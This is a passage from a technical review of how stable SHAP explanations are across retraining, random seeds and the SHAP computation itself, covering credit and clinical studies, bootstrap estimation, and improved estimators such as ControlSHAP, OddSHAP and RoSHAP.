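Most applied studies look at global importance, and many find that it changes little. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with different seeds on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, the same records that Brunet and colleagues used for card defaults. For each model, they ranked 79 features by total absolute SHAP value. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four.

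Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One of them, an indicator that the customer was using revolving credit, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. This hardly lowers Kendall's W, partly because agreement about useless features also raises it. For example, an indicator for an eight-month payment delay in April, which applied to two of the 30,000 accounts, came last in every model.

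Lin and Wang say they changed only the seed, which would make the variation they found training-procedure variance. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost gives identical models for every seed unless it samples rows or columns during training, so the seed must have controlled some kind of sampling. If it also determined which accounts went into the training set, the variation combines training-procedure variance with variance over training datasets.

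The contrast with Brunet and colleagues is due partly to the different models and partly to averaging across customers. If retraining raises a feature's attribution for some customers and lowers it for others, its global importance may barely change. A stable global ranking is therefore weak evidence that an individual applicant would get the same explanation from a retrained model.

Medical studies from 2026 have the same limitation. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* describes a model that predicts lasting nerve pain after shingles. Its developers recalculated global SHAP importance over 100 random data splits. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 2.6%. Age contributed about a third of the total importance, and its coefficient of variation was 2.1%. If the developers refitted the model for every split, these figures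 mainly measure training-data variance, although random splits of one dataset share many patients.

A bootstrap doesn't always involve retraining. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports that five features each ranked in the top five in 98 to 100 of 100 bootstrap samples drawn from a training set of 165 patients. The listed steps are to draw a sample, calculate SHAP values for the best model and rank the features, with no step for refitting the model. If the model stayed the same, the check measured how the ranking changed with the patients being explained, and the variance over training datasets is still unknown.

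Other clinical studies did refit their models. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* describes retraining on 100 bootstrap samples and counting how often each feature ranked in the top ten. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of repeat injuries after knee-ligament surgery, refitted its model 500 times and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three and top five. Both designs measure variance only in global rankings. This is mainly training-data variance, with some training-procedure variance if the seed also changed.

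*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* comes closer to measuring how stable each patient's explanation is. The paper trained models on 50 overlapping portions of its data on recovery after fracture surgery, which gave every patient ten sets of SHAP values from models that had not seen that patient. The spread across those ten sets would have given a rough idea of the explanation's stability, but the paper averaged them into one set per patient and assessed stability through the global ranks.

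### What makes the variance larger?

In linear regression, the standard error of an attribution shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases. In 2023, Poiret and colleagues tested the effect of sample size more widely, on five public datasets of 100 to 18,876 cases. For each dataset, they selected the three best models and trained them on 16 cases, then 32, and so on. At every size they used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten models that each leave out a different tenth of the sample. They then compared the SHAP values on a fixed test set.

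With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied widely between the ten versions of a model. Agreement rose with sample size on three datasets, with correlations of 0.89 for COMPAS, 0.46 for diabetes and 0.41 for Framingham. After a correction for testing five datasets, only the COMPAS result was statistically significant. On the German Credit data, agreement had almost no correlation with sample size, and the models predicted little better than chance. The experiment measures mainly training-data variance, with some training-procedure variance because Poiret and colleagues also searched at random for the best settings. Any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so explanations from models trained on separate samples would have agreed less.

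Poiret and colleagues also found that explanations from different types of model converged as the sample size grew. They compared each explanation with the average explanation at the largest sample size, so some of this convergence resulted from the choice of benchmark.

Later results suggest that more data only partly solves the problem. Lin and Wang still saw large changes in the middle ranks with 30,000 accounts. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features are interchangeable, the seed can determine which one a boosted model relies on more, however much data there is. More data should reduce the training-data variance, but the training-procedure variance may remain.

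**Correlated features.** Of the four causes, the evidence is strongest for correlation, because theory and experiments agree. Brunet and colleagues proved that, for a type of linear model, stronger correlation between two features widens the range of coefficients among nearly equally good models. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the Breast Cancer data with different seeds. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons.

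For two features to swap places often, they must also be similarly important. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places only 2% of the time, because one feature clearly mattered more. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Explanations can also change without correlation. Bensmail found that they differed between models in artificial data with uncorrelated features once the penalty varied.

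Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition 68% of the datasets were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. Part of this difference arises because a dataset with more features has more pairs that could be unstable. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 50 features form 1,225. The survey doesn't establish that adding features makes any particular pair less stable. The Golub data don't establish this either, because they have very many features but also very few patients, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

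**Flexible models.** The evidence is mixed on whether SHAP values are less stable for more flexible models. On the Breast Cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across neural networks with different seeds, compared with 37% across XGBoost models. Sampling in the SHAP calculation for the networks explained only a small part of the gap. But when they compared XGBoost settings on eight datasets, deep trees were unstable on four and shallow, fast-learning trees on six, so greater depth did not mean greater instability.

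*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models of how companies ship goods, using 47 features and all 190 pairs of 20 seeds. A linear model had the most stable full global ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, while two kinds of tree model averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. The tree models did worse because many of the 47 features had almost no importance, and the order of those features was mostly noise. For the five most important features, the tree models were the most stable. Two retrained tree models typically shared four or more of their top five features, whereas two neural networks shared fewer than three. The differences between seeds are training-procedure variance if the seeds controlled only the training, but they also include variance from the data split if the seeds changed it.

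## How much variation comes from the SHAP calculation itself?

Rerunning SHAP on the same trained model can change which features seem to matter most. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) ran KernelSHAP several times on one case from a dataset of dry beans, with identical settings, and got different sets of top four features. This variation, called explainer variance, comes from sampling coalitions and background rows, and a developer can reduce both sources by using more computing time.

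### Sampling coalitions and background rows

With 15 features there are 32,768 coalitions. Given a budget of 1,200, KernelSHAP evaluates all 240 coalitions in which only one or two features are present or absent, because these have the most weight in its regression. It then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining 32,526. Kelodjou and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to this random draw.

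The error is easiest to see in permutation sampling. For the invented lender with two features, the applicant's debt contributed 20 points when income came first and 15 when debt came first, so the standard deviation between orders is 2.5 points. Averaging over 100 random orders therefore gives a standard error of 0.25 points.

The background rows work in a similar way. Because Shapley values are linear, an attribution calculated from K background rows is the average of the K attributions calculated from each row alone. When the new applicant is compared separately with each of the lender's four earlier applicants, debt receives 30, 40, 0 and 0 points. The average is 17.5, as before, but the standard deviation is about 18. If the lender drew 100 rows at random from a large population with these four types in equal numbers, the standard error of the average would be about 1.8 points.

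For M sampled orders and K background rows, the variance of the attribution is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j)=V_{\text{retraining}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{row}}}{K}$$

Here σ<sub>order</sub> and σ<sub>row</sub> are the two standard deviations just calculated, and V<sub>retraining</sub> combines the training-data and training-procedure variance. More computation reduces only the last two terms. Suppose retraining alone gives the attribution to debt a standard error of 5 points. With 100 orders and 100 rows, the total standard error is 5.3 points. With 10,000 of each, the error between SHAP runs falls from 1.8 points to 0.18, but the total falls only to 5.0.

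In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured how the background rows affect SHAP values for a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background samples of each size and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 admissions. Increasing the sample size from 100 rows to 1,000 reduced the variance of the attribution to age, summed over the admissions, from 153 to 11. The median fall across the 21 measurements was about thirteenfold, close to the tenfold fall the formula gives.

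Global rankings also became steadier, although the exact order still changed between samples of 1,000 rows. Features near the top and bottom of the ranking moved less than those in the middle. Yuan and colleagues recommended using as many rows as computing resources allow, since the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of rows.

### Model seeds and explainer seeds

Hwang and colleagues compared the variation from rerunning SHAP with the variation from retraining the model. They used two small datasets and two large ones, and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. To measure the variation from SHAP, they ran it five times on one trained model, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows. To measure the variation from training, they fixed SHAP's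 settings and changed the seed used to train and select the model. They compared every pair of runs for every test case.

On the small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer seed, though not for every kind of model. On the large datasets, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, changing the explainer seed caused more. The table shows how often two SHAP runs on the same FT-Transformer disagreed when KernelSHAP used random background rows.

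| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top three features differ | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The same runs look almost identical when measured by the distance between their lists of attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences). Hwang and colleagues compared this distance, and disagreement about the top three features, with baselines from random models of how explanations might vary. The share of distances above the baseline rounded to 0% on every dataset, while disagreement about the top three features exceeded its baseline in 24% to 49% of comparisons. A tiny change can reorder features that have similar attributions.

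The top-three baseline is stricter than the distance baseline, however. Replacing a single feature is enough to exceed the top-three baseline. The distance baseline is calculated as if every explanation distributed a total of 0.4 in predicted probability among the features, whatever the dataset. For Give Me Some Credit, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, but the distance between a run with random rows and one with the full background averaged at most 0.010. The 0% figure is therefore weak evidence of stability. How often the most important feature changed is easier to interpret and needs no baseline. For 68% of the 9,000 test applicants in Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature was not the same in all five runs.

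Alice, the declined applicant in the paper's example, is based on a real case in German Credit whose predicted probability of being a bad risk was 94%. Across five runs, her number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh in importance. Her case is extreme; for the median applicant in that dataset, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs. But confident predictions did not always have stable explanations, and on Give Me Some Credit their feature rankings sometimes varied more than those for uncertain predictions.

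Two further results help separate the effects of background sampling and coalition sampling. On Diabetes, KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, and disagreement between runs fell to practically zero when all 313 training rows served as background. On German Credit, it could evaluate only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. Even with the full background, the top three features for the two neural networks differed between runs in about 9% to 13% of comparisons, which suggests that coalition sampling caused the remaining disagreement.

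On Give Me Some Credit, the budget again covered every coalition, so most of the disagreement probably came from the background rows. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,600 reduced how often the top three features differed, from 49% to 19%. The finding that, on large datasets, rerunning SHAP matters more than retraining therefore applies to backgrounds of 100 rows. With more rows, retraining could matter more, because the effect of the model seed would remain.

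Every model for a given dataset used the same training split, so the experiment does not measure training-data variance. A new sample of applicants might have changed the explanations more than either seed did, including on the large datasets.

Five runs per source also give only a rough estimate for any one person, and the ten pairs of runs are not independent. Hwang and colleagues caution that their explainer seed did not control coalition sampling on German Credit, so those results mix the two random steps. They also used general-purpose SHAP methods for every model, although TreeSHAP would have removed coalition sampling for the tree models.

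### Stable values from a compressed background

A developer can use k-means clustering to make reruns agree without using more background rows. The clustering divides the training data into groups of similar people and represents each group by its centre. SHAP uses these centres as background rows, and KernelSHAP weights each by the size of its group. The clustering usually finds similar centres each time, so the attributions hardly change between runs.

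However, a model's prediction for the centre of a group can differ from its average prediction for the group's members. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk for debts above €50,000, and four people in a group of ten have debts above that amount. The model adds 12 points on average across the group, but if the group's average debt is €45,000, it adds nothing for the centre. Every run repeats this difference, so comparing runs can't reveal it.

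Hwang and colleagues checked how far such explanations were from those based on the full training data. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-means, and in 6% when it consisted of random rows. K-means was much more stable than random sampling, but much less accurate for comparing an applicant with the whole training population. If the developer instead wants to compare her with a set of typical profiles, the K-means values do that. Some of the paper's comparisons for neural networks are less reliable because the models in the two sets of runs gave slightly different predictions, but the decision trees did not have this problem.

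Compress Then Explain, a method that selects a representative set of real rows, stayed much closer to the full-background result than K-means did. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of run pairs that disagreed about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but it slightly increased that share on the two small datasets.

Kelodjou and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they stopped choosing coalitions at random. Their version of KernelSHAP completes one layer of coalitions before moving to the next. The first layer contains the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, the second contains those with two present or two absent, and so on. If the budget covers only complete layers, every run uses the same coalitions and gives the same result.

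Using only the first layer is very fast, and on several datasets the attributions were close to the exact SHAP values. But for a random forest trained on credit-card defaults, the first-layer values explained on average only 2% of the variation in the exact values across features, even though repeated runs agreed perfectly.

### More accurate estimators

Other methods reduce the error from sampling coalitions without settling for a fixed approximation. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) introduces ControlSHAP, which uses the same sampled coalitions to estimate Shapley values for the model and for a simple approximation of it whose Shapley values are known. If the sample overstates a feature's Shapley value in the approximation, it has probably overstated it in the model too, so the method subtracts a multiple of the known error from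 the model's estimate. When the two errors have correlation ρ, the best multiple leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variance, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

On German Credit, versions of ControlSHAP removed 83% to 94% of the variance for logistic regression and 55% to 87% for a neural network. For a random forest, they removed only 14% to 24%, because a smooth approximation fits the jumps in its predictions poorly.

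*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaced the simple approximation with a tree model fitted to the sampled coalition values. The method calculates the tree model's Shapley values exactly and uses sampled coalitions to correct for what the trees missed. With 40 coalitions per feature, the average squared error over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. The typical error fell from about 3% to about 1% of the overall size of the attributions.

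*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why it helps to evaluate each coalition together with its complement, the set of features left out. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is equal for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values. This led to a further improvement, the estimator OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part. It had the best average rank of 11 estimators over eight tasks, at about 100 evaluations per feature.

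*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) added a way to choose coalitions during the calculation, based on the values already observed. Across 14 tasks, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Choosing the coalitions takes time, so the method saves time overall when a single evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or longer. For faster models, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner.

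*Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a method that computes exact SHAP values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible. Its tests confirmed that LeverageSHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP that samples coalitions more efficiently, is more accurate than the original. These tests, like those of Witter and colleagues, used a single background row, so they measure only the error from sampling coalitions. A better coalition estimator would have done little to reduce variation on the Give Me Some Credit dataset in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, because KernelSHAP already evaluated every coalition there.

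### Rerun error and retraining error

Some estimators include a measure of their precision. *Shapley Values* gives approximate standard errors for paired permutation sampling and finds them very accurate in a simulation. ShapleyOG returns a probability distribution for the attributions, whose spread reflects uncertainty about the coalitions it has not evaluated. Both measures describe how far an estimate may be from the exact SHAP value for one trained model.

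Such a standard error does not measure the uncertainty from the training data, because averaging more SHAP runs makes it smaller without changing how far retraining would move the attribution. A large variance between runs is a useful warning, because the total variance is at least as large as the between-run variance averaged over trained models. The total variance can still be large when the variance between runs is small.

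Exact TreeSHAP makes the mistake especially easy, because its reruns give identical values when the background rows are fixed. This agreement can mean little, as the Diabetes results show. Using the full background practically eliminated disagreement between SHAP runs, but in the main experiment a new model seed generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did, even though every model was trained on the same 313 patients.

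## How can the variance be estimated by retraining?

The training-data variance measures how much attributions vary across many training sets, but a real lender has only one. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which treats the lender's data as if they were the whole population and draws new datasets from them. The differences between these datasets approximate the differences between real samples.

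### The procedure

For one declined applicant, the analyst would do the following:

1. Draw as many rows from the training data as it contains, with replacement. Some past applicants then appear several times and others not at all. If a customer has several rows, draw whole customers.
2. Repeat everything that produced the original model, including filling in missing values, selecting features, tuning the settings and training.
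3. Calculate the applicant's SHAP values for the new model, using the same background rows every time.
4. Repeat these steps a few hundred times and examine the distribution of each attribution. Its standard deviation estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of the values form an interval.

Shortening the second step can omit a source of variance. Suppose the lender chose 20 of 100 features because they predicted default in the original data. If every run keeps those 20, the variance estimate leaves out the chance that another sample would have led to a different choice.

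If each run also uses a new training seed, the standard deviation includes training-procedure variance. To separate the two, the analyst can train R models with different seeds on each resampled dataset and average their attributions. The variance of these averages across datasets is

$$V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{procedure}}}{R}$$

The differences between models trained on the same dataset give an estimate of V<sub>procedure</sub>, and subtracting its share leaves the training-data variance.

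Some software uses "bootstrap" for a different calculation. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026), the built-in bootstrap in the R package shapr redraws coalitions. The model stays the same, so this bootstrap measures explainer variance.

Bootstrapping global importance can't replace bootstrapping the SHAP values of the individual applicant. As Caraker and colleagues note, the variance of a feature's global importance across models is at most the average variance of its absolute attributions for individuals. They also argue that individual rankings are on average at least as unstable as the global one, but this doesn't always follow. If debt is clearly the top feature for half of all applicants and income for the other half, the two may swap places in the global ranking from one model to the next while every applicant's top feature stays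 the same.

### What the interval covers

In the earlier example with two correlated features, the attribution to debt had a standard error of 0.45. If a lender's model produced an attribution of 0.6 to debt for the applicant, the 95% interval would be about −0.3 to 1.5. This interval is meant to contain the average attribution over all training sets of that size. An attribution from another training set has its own error, so it would fall outside the interval about one time in six.

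An analyst who reports the average attribution over k retrained models needs a different calculation. Golchian and Wright use this formula for the variance of the average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar\phi)=\left(\frac{1}{k}+c\right)\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b=1}^{k}\left(\phi_b-\bar\phi\right)^2$$

With c = 0, the estimated variance shrinks towards zero as the analyst retrains more models, even without new data. The models share training cases, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would. A standard correction sets c to the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases, which is 0.25 for repeated 80/20 splits. With 15 models, which Golchian and Wright adopt from earlier work, the corrected interval is about 2.2 times as wide as the uncorrected one. In their simulations of global SHAP importance, uncorrected intervals generally contained the target much less often than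 the nominal 95%. The correction helped, but it rests on assumptions that real data often violate.

Variance estimates from random portions of the data need an adjustment too. For a simple average, the variance across random 80% portions is a quarter of the variance across independent samples of the full size. If attributions behave similarly, the analyst should multiply the variance across portions by four.

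### Where the bootstrap can fail

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original applicants, some of them more than once. If the lender tunes the model by cross-validation, copies of the same applicant can end up in both the training and validation parts. Models that memorise individual applicants then look better than they are, so the tuning may choose settings that make the model too flexible. Keeping all copies of an applicant in the same part prevents this.

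Duplicates can also change which features a tree uses. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* reports simulations in which forests grown on bootstrap samples selected features with many categories more often, even though no feature carried any information. With one type of forest, sampling without replacement removed this bias. A large gap between the average attribution over the bootstrap runs and the original attribution suggests that resampling has changed how the model behaves.

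**Many features.** The evidence comes from linear regression, where an attribution is a coefficient times a constant, so any error in the coefficient's interval carries over to the attribution's. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) found that resampling whole rows makes intervals too wide as the number of features grows relative to the number of cases. With one feature for every ten cases, some intervals were already 15% too wide. The residual bootstrap instead keeps the feature values and resamples only the model's errors. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) found that, with three features for every ten cases, the residual bootstrap tends to give too little spread, while resampling rows gives too much. The Golub data, with 99 gene probes for every patient, are far outside the range where either method has a good record.

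A feature's attribution is exactly zero in any run where feature selection drops the feature or the trees don't use it. Standard bootstrap theory assumes that an estimate changes smoothly with the data, but a tree can switch abruptly from one feature to another. An interval for a tree model is therefore approximate, and the share of runs with zero attribution is worth reporting with it.

**Biased models.** The bootstrap doesn't detect bias. In the earlier example, where a straight line was fitted to a curved relationship, the bootstrap interval can be narrow and still exclude the attribution that the true relationship would give.

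### How many runs?

The total computing time is roughly the number of runs times the time needed to tune and train one model. If each run takes ten minutes, 200 runs take about 33 hours on one computer, or 20 minutes on a hundred computers in parallel.

The number of runs, B, also determines how precisely the analyst knows the standard deviation. If the attributions are roughly normal, its relative error is about

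$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(B-1)}}$$

which is 24% for 10 runs, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000. The ends of a 95% interval need more runs than the standard deviation does, because few runs fall in the outer 5%. Ten runs are enough to reveal a badly unstable attribution, but they can't locate the ends of its interval unless the analyst assumes a particular shape for the distribution.

### RoSHAP

Xiang and colleagues built a feature-ranking method, RoSHAP, on the bootstrap. Each run draws a training sample, fits a model, and calculates SHAP values for the cases left out of the sample. In symbols, the model of attributions with exact zeros described earlier is

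$$T_{ij}\sim w_{ij}\,\delta_0+(1-w_{ij})\,G_{ij}$$

Here T<sub>ij</sub> is the attribution to feature j for case i, w<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of an exact zero (δ<sub>0</sub>), and G<sub>ij</sub> is the distribution of the other values. For each run, the method adds up the absolute attributions to a feature over all the explained cases, which gives a total U<sub>j</sub>. It then scores the feature by how this total varies between runs:

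$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

P<sub>0j</sub> is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m<sub>j</sub> is the median of the nonzero totals, and s<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores highly if the models use it often, rely on it heavily and do so to a similar degree in each run.

The score can't replace a standard error, because features with different standard deviations can have the same score. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, and so does one with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, provided neither total is ever zero. The distribution of T<sub>ij</sub> is more useful to an individual applicant, and the method estimates that too. For a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, Xiang and colleagues map the median and standard deviation of each patch's attribution across 50 retrained models.

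RoSHAP allows the analyst to screen out weak features before resampling starts, and its experiments kept the model settings fixed across runs. The results therefore don't include any variance from feature screening and tuning.

In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten features carried a real signal. The table shows how well an XGBoost model's SHAP values identified them.

| Method | Real signals in the top 12 | Lowest rank of a real signal |
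|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bootstrap runs | 8 | 85 |
| 10 bootstrap runs | 8 | 317 |
| One training run | 4, or 5 counting one at rank 12 | 670 |

The paper's text gives four for the single run, but its table of results puts a fifth real signal exactly at rank 12.

The single run may have been unusually bad. It gave zero importance to the strongest signal, which received a nonzero total in all 1,000 bootstrap runs. LIME, another explanation method, ranked the same feature second, which is hard to explain if both methods examined the same model. An average over many single runs would have been a fairer comparison. The simulation tests only whether the method finds the right features. Since Xiang and colleagues generated the data themselves, they could have drawn fresh training sets to check more directly whether the bootstrap gave the right variance.

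### Does the normality theorem hold?

Xiang and colleagues argue that ten runs can be enough because U<sub>j</sub> is approximately normal, so its mean and standard deviation describe the whole distribution. Their theorem relies on a version of the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent quantities is roughly normal. They assume that a feature's attributions are independent across cases.

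This assumption is implausible, because all the attributions in one run come from the same fitted model. If that model makes little use of debt, nearly everyone's attribution to debt will be small. In a linear model with a fixed background, the total is

$$U_j=|\beta_j|\sum_i |x_{ij}-\mu_j|$$

If the explained cases stay the same, only β<sub>j</sub> changes between runs. Explaining more cases increases U<sub>j</sub> by a constant factor, but its distribution still has the same shape as that of |β<sub>j</sub>|. For a useless feature, whose coefficient is negative as often as positive, this shape is half a bell curve with its peak at zero.

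Assuming independence also understates the spread. With 200 explained cases whose feature values are normally distributed, the theorem's variance formula would give a standard deviation about 11 times too small for this linear model. The RoSHAP score avoids this error because it uses the standard deviation observed across runs.

The totals may be close to normal for other reasons, such as a coefficient that is roughly normal and well away from zero. Of the three features whose distributions Xiang and colleagues plotted, two were approximately normal and the third was slightly skewed. On the Golub data, they found that a few patients could dominate the variance, so another condition of the theorem failed and they estimated the distributions without assuming normality. Before relying on ten runs, an analyst would need evidence of normality for that feature, which takes more than ten runs to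 obtain.

### Interval-valued SHAP for trees

Zhu and colleagues' method of adding imaginary cases to a tree with fixed splits avoids retraining. If a leaf holds N training cases, n of which defaulted, adding m cases could move its predicted risk anywhere between

$$\frac{n}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+m}{N+m}$$

An algorithm finds the lower end of the interval by placing the imaginary cases one at a time in whichever leaf lowers the attribution most, and the upper end by placing them where they raise it most. A second version averages over random placements and gives narrower intervals.

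With two imaginary cases, a decision tree for diabetes gave blood glucose an absolute attribution of 0.137 for one patient, with an interval of 0.133 to 0.141. Body mass index received 0.130, with an interval of 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both rank clearly above age, whose interval ends at 0.073.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the intervals reflect the effect of retraining by training 100 models on bootstrap samples and recording the range of each attribution. For each person, they then checked whether the features with the widest intervals also had the widest bootstrap ranges. The table gives the average rank correlation.

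| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The correlations for forests are high, but they depend only on the order of the features. Intervals a tenth as wide would have given the same correlations. Some of the agreement probably comes from features that the model barely uses, which have narrow ranges by either method.

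The intervals from interval-valued SHAP can be far too narrow. In a leaf where 10 of 30 cases defaulted, adding two imaginary cases gives a range of 31% to 37.5%. An ordinary 95% interval for the leaf's risk runs from about 16% to 50%, even with the tree's splits fixed. Interval-valued SHAP is therefore more useful for finding a person's most fragile attributions with little computation than for measuring how much they would vary across training datasets.

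### Gaussian process models

A Gaussian process model produces a probability distribution over possible prediction functions. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which typically favours smooth functions, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, showed how to carry this uncertainty through to SHAP values. The value of every coalition has a normal distribution under the posterior, and Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so they are jointly normal too:

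$$\phi\sim\mathcal{N}\left(A\,m,\;A\,K A^{\top}\right)$$

The vector m holds the average value of each coalition, K holds the variances and covariances of those values, and A is the matrix that converts coalition values into Shapley values. The covariances matter because an attribution is calculated from differences between coalition values. If two coalition values are both very uncertain but always rise and fall together by the same amount, their difference is certain.

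The method, GP-SHAP, also gives covariances between different people's attributions, which the RoSHAP theorem assumes to be zero. An extended version also accounts for the error from sampling coalitions. On a dataset of house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, the uncertainty from the model and the sampling error both generally fell when Chau and colleagues used more training data and more coalitions. The sampling error was about the same for every feature, while the uncertainty from the model varied.

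The order of operations matters when the analyst computes global importance from these distributions. Averaging the absolute values of an uncertain attribution gives a larger number than taking the absolute value of its average. On the Breast Cancer data, one measurement overtook another under the first method because its attributions were more uncertain.

A posterior distribution describes which functions are plausible given the prior and the observed data, which stay fixed, so it differs from a distribution over training sets. For an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, a typical Gaussian process predicts close to its prior mean. Retrained models would therefore give her similar attributions, and the bootstrap variance would be small even though the posterior uncertainty would be large. In this case the posterior is a better warning, but only if the prior is reasonable.

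The calculations are specific to Gaussian processes, so a lender using boosted trees can't apply them to its own model. Their computing time also grows exponentially with the number of features. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) reduces this to quadratic growth for a class of Gaussian processes that add up separate effects and interactions.

### Average the explanations or the models?

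After retraining a model many times, the lender could average the SHAP values or combine the models into an ensemble and explain that. For local SHAP values with a fixed background, the two give the same result. If the ensemble's prediction is the average of B models' predictions, the value of every coalition is also an average, and linearity gives

$$\phi_j(f_{\text{ens}})=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_j(f_b)$$

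Paillard and colleagues give the same argument for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks. For SHAP, the ensemble must average the models' predictions on the same scale as the SHAP values. If two models predict risks of 10% and 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 30%, whereas averaging the log odds gives 25%. The separate models' SHAP values in log odds therefore don't average to those of an ensemble that averages probabilities.

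Because SHAP values are linear, a doctor could also explain a combined prediction exactly by averaging the patient's SHAP values over the networks, even when the networks rank features differently. This qualifies Matijevic and Yau's conclusion that combining networks makes them harder to interpret. On the Framingham heart data, the two blood-pressure readings ranked as the most important features in one network and near the bottom in some others.

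Global importance scores average the absolute values of attributions, so they ignore sign. If debt's attribution for an applicant is +10 points in one model and −10 in another, its attribution in the ensemble is zero, but its average absolute attribution is 10. Averaging global importance scores across models therefore counts disagreement between the models as importance.

Paillard and colleagues studied this choice for other global measures, including LOCO and SAGE. LOCO trains a second model without a feature and measures how much the prediction error rises. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide a model's reduction in error among its features. For both, they proved that the error in the importance score depends mainly on the model's excess risk, the amount by which its prediction error exceeds the lowest possible. Averaging the scores of separate models does not reduce their excess risks,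 but an ensemble usually predicts better than its members do on average, so its importance scores come from a better model.

For LOCO with squared error, their formula is

$$\psi_{\text{ens}}-\psi_\star\approx\left(\psi_{\text{sub}}-\psi_\star\right)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)$$

Here ψ<sub>⋆</sub> is the true importance, ψ<sub>ens</sub> is the ensemble's score, ψ<sub>sub</sub> is the average of the separate scores, and ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error of ψ<sub>ens</sub> is 55% of the error of ψ<sub>sub</sub>. The proof requires the models with and without the feature to be equally biased, which may not be true in practice. The ensemble's advantage nearly disappears for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the rise in error, because the same model makes the predictions before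 and after shuffling.

In simulations, the ensemble's LOCO and SAGE scores were closer to the true values than averages of separate scores were. Averaging sometimes reduced the variance more, but the remaining bias made the total error larger. A lender who chose the method with more stable results could therefore choose the less accurate one.

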